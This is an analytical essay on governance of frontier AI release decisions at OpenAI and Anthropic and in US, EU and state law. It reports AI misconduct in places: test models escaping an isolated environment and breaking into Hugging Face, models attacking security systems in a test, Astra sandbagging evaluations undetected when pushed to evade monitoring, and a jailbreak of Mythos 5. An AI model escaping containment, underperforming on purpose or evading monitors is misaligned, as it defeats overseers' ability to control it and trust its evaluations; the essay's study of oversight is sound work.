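A release decision starts with the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group judges whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold and recommends the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's advice. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision in practice. The board's safety committee then oversees the decision.

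Altman can therefore release a model against the advisory group's recommendation, and the committee can stop a release that both he and the advisory group support. It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right", which a contract between the Foundation and the company will set out. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

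Suppose the committee would recognise half of the unsafe models that the leadership approves, if it examined them properly. If every release needs the committee's signature and it examines each model properly, it stops half of the unsafe ones. If models are released unless the committee objects, and it has time to examine only one in four, it stops one in eight of the unsafe ones.

Somebody also has to interpret the framework. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it did not think this model could. The watchdog replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). That objection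 is reasonable, because a company that decides what its own rule means during a launch has nearly as much freedom as it would without the rule.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain describes it as narrower and weaker than the first. It leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. If that reading is right, the law holds OpenAI to less than the company promised in its first document.

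### The committee's record

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said its requests for more data had caused delays in many other cases, and he reported no pushback. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than monitor, but it doesn't establish which models were delayed, for how long, or what would have happened if Altman had refused.

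The committee's role in the larger events of that summer is less clear. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed such tests three days later. The committee oversees development as well as release, but a test continues unless someone stops it. Employees far below the committee decided not to stop, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

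The framework required safeguards for a model at the Critical level but did not specify them. OpenAI had planned to do so before any model reached that level. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. The company had already begun tightening its research systems after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was under way.

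On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. In under four weeks, OpenAI had worked out what a Critical model needed and decided that its own model passed, before the revision of the framework was finished.

The evidence was mixed. In one test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Astra made no attempts, while its predecessor, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of cases. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, which makes its good results somewhat less reassuring. No rule written in advance could have specified how much to discount them, so leaving the question to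 judgment was reasonable. However, the people who made that judgment also had a product to launch, which may have biased them.

OpenAI did not say in its August and September announcements who had approved the release, or mention the committee. It is also unclear whether the committee had a role in delaying GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained it publicly. A company may hold a model back because it expects its committee to object, so the committee could have influenced these delays without acting, but none of them is a known use of its power to halt a release.

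### Directors on both boards

In late 2025 the committee had four members. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and gets the same information as its directors. The other three were also directors of the company. A person on both boards has to approve the company's plans in one role and stop them in the other. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run businesses that are significant customers of OpenAI.

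California and Delaware had anticipated part of this problem. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, one of them Kolter. In September 2026, weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the American government's centre for testing AI models. He attends the company's board as an observer without a vote, and the Foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

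Christiano's appointment comes close to Rogoff's idea of choosing a delegate for their known views. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also knows enough to question the company's tests. But if the committee's other members are unchanged and it decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need at least one company director's vote to stop a release.

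Members also need time and help to oversee the company, but they all serve part-time, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to assist them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee therefore probably depends on OpenAI's own staff for most of what it knows, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's. Changes among those staff also affect the committee. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

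### The panel that would have verified AGI

OpenAI also once agreed to let outsiders check its judgment of whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft's original licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The board could therefore cut off its largest investor's access to new technology by declaring AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This was contingent control, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. According to OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft's rights to models and products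 ran to 2032 whatever the panel decided.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but not a late one, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. The fixed dates limited the damage from either mistake. If OpenAI had persuaded the panel to accept a declaration in 2027, Microsoft would have lost the research rights about three years early but kept its rights to the models.

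In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they renegotiated the deal, which ended the clause, according to Willison, who tracked its successive wordings. Field's *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* reports that the new terms also made the partnership less exclusive. OpenAI had never made a declaration for the panel to judge. Both companies were well advised and had a strong financial reason to define AGI well, but they evidently preferred to drop a trigger that depended on the definition.

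### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to become more profit-driven than their own shareholders want. Suppose a share is worth 100 while a company behaves well and 110 if it behaves badly, and each shareholder would give up 30 to prevent the bad behaviour, so they would all vote against it. A bidder who plans to behave badly offers 105 a share, and will pay only 100 to anyone it forces out after winning. A small shareholder can't affect the outcome, so selling gains 5 if the bid succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. Everyone therefore sells, and the company changes in a way they all dislike.

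*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea of amoral drift to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies limit shareholders' control, but the chapter warns that profit can still prevail through employees and major backers, as it seemed to in November 2023. Microsoft's job offer worked somewhat like a takeover bid. Even an employee who cared about OpenAI's mission might well have signed the letter, because hundreds of colleagues were signing it and one more signature made little difference to the company's future, while signing protected the employee's own job and shares.

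We would also expect the same letter from people who sincerely thought the board had made a terrible mistake, so we can't tell from it how much of the revolt was drift. The 2025 agreement also weakens part of the argument, because nobody can buy the Foundation's power over directors in a takeover unless the Foundation gives it up, and the attorneys general have no shares to protect. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

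Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard have nearly the opposite worry, that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. In a paper whose abstract LexBlog published, they report finding only one precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They argue that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. When Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, some American states sold their investments in its owner, Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream there.

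One ice cream company is weak evidence about AI, where a bad release could harm people who never invested in the company. But the objection to guardians who choose their own successors also applies to the Foundation's board. The attorneys general answer it only in part, because they can enforce the agreement but can't pick better directors. Both criticisms can be true. Ben & Jerry's guardians had the power to refuse to sell ice cream but couldn't stop Unilever from bypassing them. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement.

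OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. That would add many more people who gain from a quick release, even if the Foundation keeps all its powers. Directors could drift toward favoring profit even without these shareholders' votes. Aprill said of the directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

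## Anthropic: a safety officer, a board and a trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in November 2026 it became the first of the two companies to go public. The new shareholders have a claim on profits but almost no influence, because a trust whose members own no stock elects most of the directors and the founders control nearly every other vote. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, however, are mainly responsible for decisions about dangerous models. They follow the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which leaves far more to their judgment than it did in 2023.

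### From fixed triggers to arguments

The first version of the policy set fixed rules for controls and tests. A model that reached a defined capability needed a higher "AI Safety Level", and Anthropic promised not to train or release such a model without the controls listed for that level. The company also had to repeat its tests every three months, use 1 per cent of its computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and keep a margin below the danger level equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

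Anthropic dropped most of these numbers in October 2024. Until then, the plan was for the board to approve the tests in advance. Staff now had to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold, using whatever tests they thought best. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or exaggerate familiar ones, and because the best tests changed too often for the board to keep up.

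Version 3, from February 2026, also no longer lists the controls that future models would need, because the company had found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, the developer should make a strong argument that nobody who uses or steals the model will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

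The research threshold shows why Anthropic found fixed triggers hard to write. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic then set the threshold in version 3 at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant overall progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company chose overall progress. By July it had also decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other things slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

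But fixed numbers make breaches easy to see. A missed date, for example, is easier to catch than a company's decision to accept a weak argument. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that one round of tests had been three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

The company also relaxed some rules shortly before they would have applied. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its third security level had to stop. Eight days later it first applied that level to a model. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect this. That may well be right, but a company that expected to miss its own standard could have made the same change.

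The choice of decision-maker matters more when a policy moves from triggers to arguments. Suppose the evidence suggests a 2 per cent chance that releasing a model would cause serious harm. If the policy lists the necessary controls, a bold official and a cautious one can both check the list and reach the same answer. If the policy requires a strong argument instead, an official who would tolerate a 5 per cent risk will approve the model and one who would tolerate only 1 per cent will not. They may also disagree about whether the risk is 2 per cent. As with the weak drug trial, when the evidence is poor, the decision depends mostly on how the official weighs the two errors.

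### The argument about rivals

Anthropic also rewrote the policy because of competition. In the earlier version, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out alone and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" by itself. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

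If four developers each impose an independent 3 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 11.5 per cent. If one of them stops, the total falls only to 8.7 per cent, and that developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Stopping may therefore look like a large sacrifice for a small gain. But all four can reason this way, and if they do, the risk stays at 11.5 per cent, even though all of them might prefer that everybody stopped.

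The policy therefore keeps two commitments to delay, both of which depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their precautions, delaying until it has done so. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is careless or secretive.

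Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks best. The six-week delay it announced in November 2026 seems to have been such a pause, but under the policy, outsiders can't count on another.

### How a decision moves through the company

Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the main document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts draft it, and colleagues look for gaps and weak reasoning. The draft and their criticisms go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already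 analysed.

Requiring both executives to approve is approval in series, which favours caution while a model is awaiting release. But the second approval adds less if the two people think alike. Under the policy, the officer is a "designated member of staff" with no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but has spent years working towards the same goals as the chief executive and owns a large stake in the company. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches, although a report about the officer must go to a board member too.

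The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals impose much the same risk anyway. Extra approvals make sense here because every developer can use that argument, and it becomes more tempting as competition grows.

The requirement has two weaknesses. First, since the officer interprets the policy, management will presumably be the first to judge whether the argument about rivals played "a major role". Boeing had a similar power when it decided which changes to the 737 MAX to identify as significant. Second, a Risk Report mostly covers models already in use, and the policy doesn't specify what would happen to them if the trust refused to approve the report.

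| Decision | Chief executive and safety officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow | Decide | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' risk | Must approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Gives advice |
| Voluntary outside review of a report | May arrange | No stated role | Can require |
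| Choice of outside reviewers | Company selects | Gives advice | Must approve |

The board can also change these rules after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. So far, the board has strengthened the trust's position. In April 2026, it gave the trust the right to require outside reviews and to veto reviewers.

### The trust's power over the board

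The Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members with no financial interest in the company who would choose a growing share of its directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this majority is four of the seven directors, though one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

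The founders control the other three seats. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock but have no vote on general matters. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders lose their extra votes once fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which makes it harder for new shareholders to take control quickly.

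The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but its appointees have not always held one. They first formed a majority in April 2026, but when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the directors in early October, one of the trust's seats was empty. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.

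### Who can overrule or enforce the trust

The trustees can't be sure of keeping their power. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, described three ways to amend it. One let a large enough majority of stockholders make changes without the trustees' consent. The lawyers defended this as a failsafe for an untried arrangement. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats on the board.

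AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected that nobody outside the company knew how large that majority was, and argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. By contrast, the Harvard scholars who warned about "self-appointed" guardians preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's partly because a supermajority of investors could end it, according to Fortune (2026). Investors need a way to remove trustees if the main danger is that trustees become foolish or self-serving, but the same clause could defeat the trust's purpose if the greater danger is that investors want a reckless release.

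The October filing included the trust agreement, which addressed the complaint about secrecy. It also seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust away from outside investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees hold a class of stock that votes only on "certain limited matters", which presumably include overruling the trust.

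If so, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in November 2023. A vote has some advantages over a threat to resign, because employees can side with the trust without giving up their jobs and a rival can't change the result by offering to hire everyone. But employees who own shares also gain from a quick release, so they could drift in the way the *Harvard Law Review* chapter described. Whether the trust could hold out in a serious dispute would depend largely on the founders, whose decisions it is supposed to check.

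The trust agreement also achieves little unless someone can enforce it in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the trustees, the company and the founders' company can all do so. Other shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation used in the press, and excluding the non-voting stakes of Amazon, Google and the company's charitable fund, that many votes would cost nearly $100 billion. Nobody who first bought shares in November 2026 could qualify before November 2027. Sharma lists no public official among those who can sue, whereas California's attorney general can sue to enforce OpenAI's promises.

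### The trustees and their critics

The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has worked mainly in global health. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, had joined. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026). Earlier appointees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. One of the five places was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus.

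Bernanke has experience making unpopular decisions in an independent institution. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, welcomed him for his judgment about how AI will affect workers and economies. But he doesn't fit Rogoff's idea of appointing someone with a known aversion to the harm in question. Paul Christiano, who left the trust in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, fit it more closely.

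Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". One reply is that trustees choose directors and don't need to test models themselves. They can also get expert help by requiring an outside review, but only if they know when to ask for one, and what they know comes largely from the company's briefings. The directors they elect are not specialists in AI safety either. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

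Another criticism is that the founders can influence who becomes a trustee. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, but they must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes co-founder Daniela Amodei. This gives the founders a chance to state their preferences before each appointment, though they can't veto a candidate or dismiss a trustee for an unwelcome decision. Trustees who were themselves chosen by people the founders liked may readily go along with those preferences. Trustees also serve renewable one-year terms, compared with 14 years for a Fed governor. Their colleagues presumably decide on renewal, so a lone dissenter is less secure than the trust as a whole.

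The trust's power to stop company decisions is also unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust's mandate as opaque but says the trust can stop such decisions. Under the scaling policy, however, the trust has no general right to stop a release, though it can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies on the argument about rivals. In other cases it would have to persuade the directors, or replace those it elects and hope the new ones overrule the chief executive. By then the model might already have been released. Replacing directors could also provoke a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

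Sharma asks whether anybody would still have the authority to delay a release after a missed revenue target, and suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic has contracts, nearly all for computing, that require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026. That is about $17 billion every 90 days, roughly its revenue in the third quarter. But existing models would keep earning money during a delay, and the company raised about $117 billion from its share sales. It could afford to wait several months, at least if customers didn't leave for a rival.

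### METR's review

Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust requests one. Otherwise, it needs one only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits significant information. The chief executive, the safety officer, the board or the trust can each declare the omissions significant. The company itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is awkward because the executives would have to declare a model dangerous for doing what they had been trying to make it do. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns in its filing that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

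Reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see the full report, except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and have 30 days to comment in public. The company can split the report among several reviewers, so a reviewer may never see the whole case. The review begins after the report has gone to the board and the trust, which usually means after the executives have decided.

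METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a review in October 2026 of one part of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

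That last doubt greatly weakens the reassurance. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods would produce a "low" verdict 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 70 per cent of the time when it is high. A "low" verdict should then reduce your estimate only to about 16 per cent. An argument that rests on limited capabilities also gets weaker with each new model.

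Based on examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have discovered this, which is a good reason to give reviewers access to confidential material.

But METR had no decision right. It couldn't require better monitoring, delay a model or make Anthropic answer its objections, and it partly depended on the company for what it saw. Like the FDA's advisory committees, it could change a decision only by persuading someone with the power to make it, such as an executive, director or trustee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture", so Anthropic's staff may well have listened.

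Anthropic itself recommends giving outsiders more power than that. In its policy, it says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A company can't give third parties this power over its rivals, and Mowshowitz doubted that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would be clearly better than no law.

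## Laws and proposals on who should decide that an AI model is too dangerous

People inside each major AI developer, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make the first decision on whether a model is too dangerous to release. Governments have begun to ask companies to explain these decisions, but few officials have clear power to overrule them. In 2026 the US Congress began to consider who should have that power.

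### What companies have written down

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

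Most frameworks use vague phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and they don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only Anthropic documented a role like chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied the best practices of its peers would have scored 75 per cent on governance, while the median score was 20 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot without any new science.

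The scores are based on written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework would score poorly. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, had also led the work that proposed the underlying standard. Anthropic has since replaced its top-scoring policy with one that leaves more to its executives' judgment.

OpenAI and Anthropic give some power to people who don't work for them, but in the other frameworks that name a decision-maker, it is someone inside the company. Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance or people they designate. At Amazon, a worrying test result goes to the head of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leaders then review the planned safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve a response,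 but it was unclear which of them would make the final decision. Meta's 2025 framework also leaves the decision to the company's own leaders.

### What the law asks of governments

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission decides which models need special precautions. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable. It can show that it complies with the Act by signing a code of practice, which, as Stelling and colleagues note, requires it to send the Commission's AI Office its safety framework. It also has to send the office a report on each model.

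Developers do not need EU approval to release a model, but the European Commission can test the model itself and, if it finds serious cause for concern, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission therefore reviews the developer's judgment of whether the model is too dangerous and can in effect replace it with its own, usually after the model is on sale.

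California's Senate Bill 53 gives the state a smaller role, and no state official decides whether a model is too dangerous. Large developers must follow their published frameworks and report serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The law may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since these are harder to violate.

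The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have ruled after a release that it had been too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

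The American and British governments also employ people to test models. Both countries set up AI safety institutes after a summit in November 2023. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new tasks included testing for cyber and biological dangers, assessing foreign models and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

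Neither institute began with the power to demand access to a model or delay its release. They test models early because developers agree to it, so a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating. The American center also had no statute of its own, so the commerce secretary could decide whether to keep it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the center in law.

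### The order of June 2026

The American government used a law meant for something else to block access to two AI models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were now subject to export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person within it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

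According to RANE (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Amazon is an awkward source because it owns a large stake in Anthropic but also develops competing models. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that nobody could release a new model if such a technique were grounds for an order (ypyl (2026), *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

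The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Its authority to impose them remained in doubt. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented because the department applied them to the mere use of a model. The libertarian Cato Institute objected that the government had in effect shut down major models without public explanation.

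### A licensed evaluator and an emergency order

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main AI safety bill before Congress. Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) announced it on 23 July, with sponsors from both parties. The bill would divide the decision that a model is too dangerous among the developer, a private evaluator and the commerce secretary. Developers would set their own risk thresholds, which must meet the Commerce Department's minimum requirements, and judge whether a model crosses them. The largest developers would also have to hire a private evaluator licensed by the department. The commerce secretary could stop a model in an emergency.

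The evaluator has to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and the feared disaster would do $1 trillion in damage. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, since the expected harm is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3 per cent, which raises the expected harm to $30 billion. Nobody can yet measure the risk precisely enough to tell those two chances apart, so the decision depends heavily on who the evaluator is.

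The evaluator would see unredacted records and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. METR had no such right when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report. The evaluator can recommend corrections, which the developer must answer within 14 days, but it can't block a release. The bill fines a developer for not answering, but apparently not for rejecting the advice. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

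The secretary can suspend a model's release, development or use inside the company. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lapses within 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary must make a fresh finding to renew it. The secretary has to consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

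According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The bill would also override California and New York laws on the same subjects. It may not pass soon, since LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

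### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

In June, Anthropic called for governments to be able to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The bill it circulated privately, which Politico published in October, would make that power hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

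Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

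Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience with a "capricious" government, but also considers its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from each of five developers, and a harsh report has a 40 per cent chance of losing it that client. Reporting honestly that a model is dangerous then costs it $4 million on average. If approving the model carries a 10 per cent chance of losing its licence, and with it all five clients, leniency costs $5 million on average, so honesty is slightly better for the evaluator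 financially. An evaluator that needs no licence has only its reputation to lose, and a licensed one with a single client would lose only $1 million on average by being lenient. Since few developers are large enough to need an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act, its licensed evaluators may not have many clients either. The bill also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

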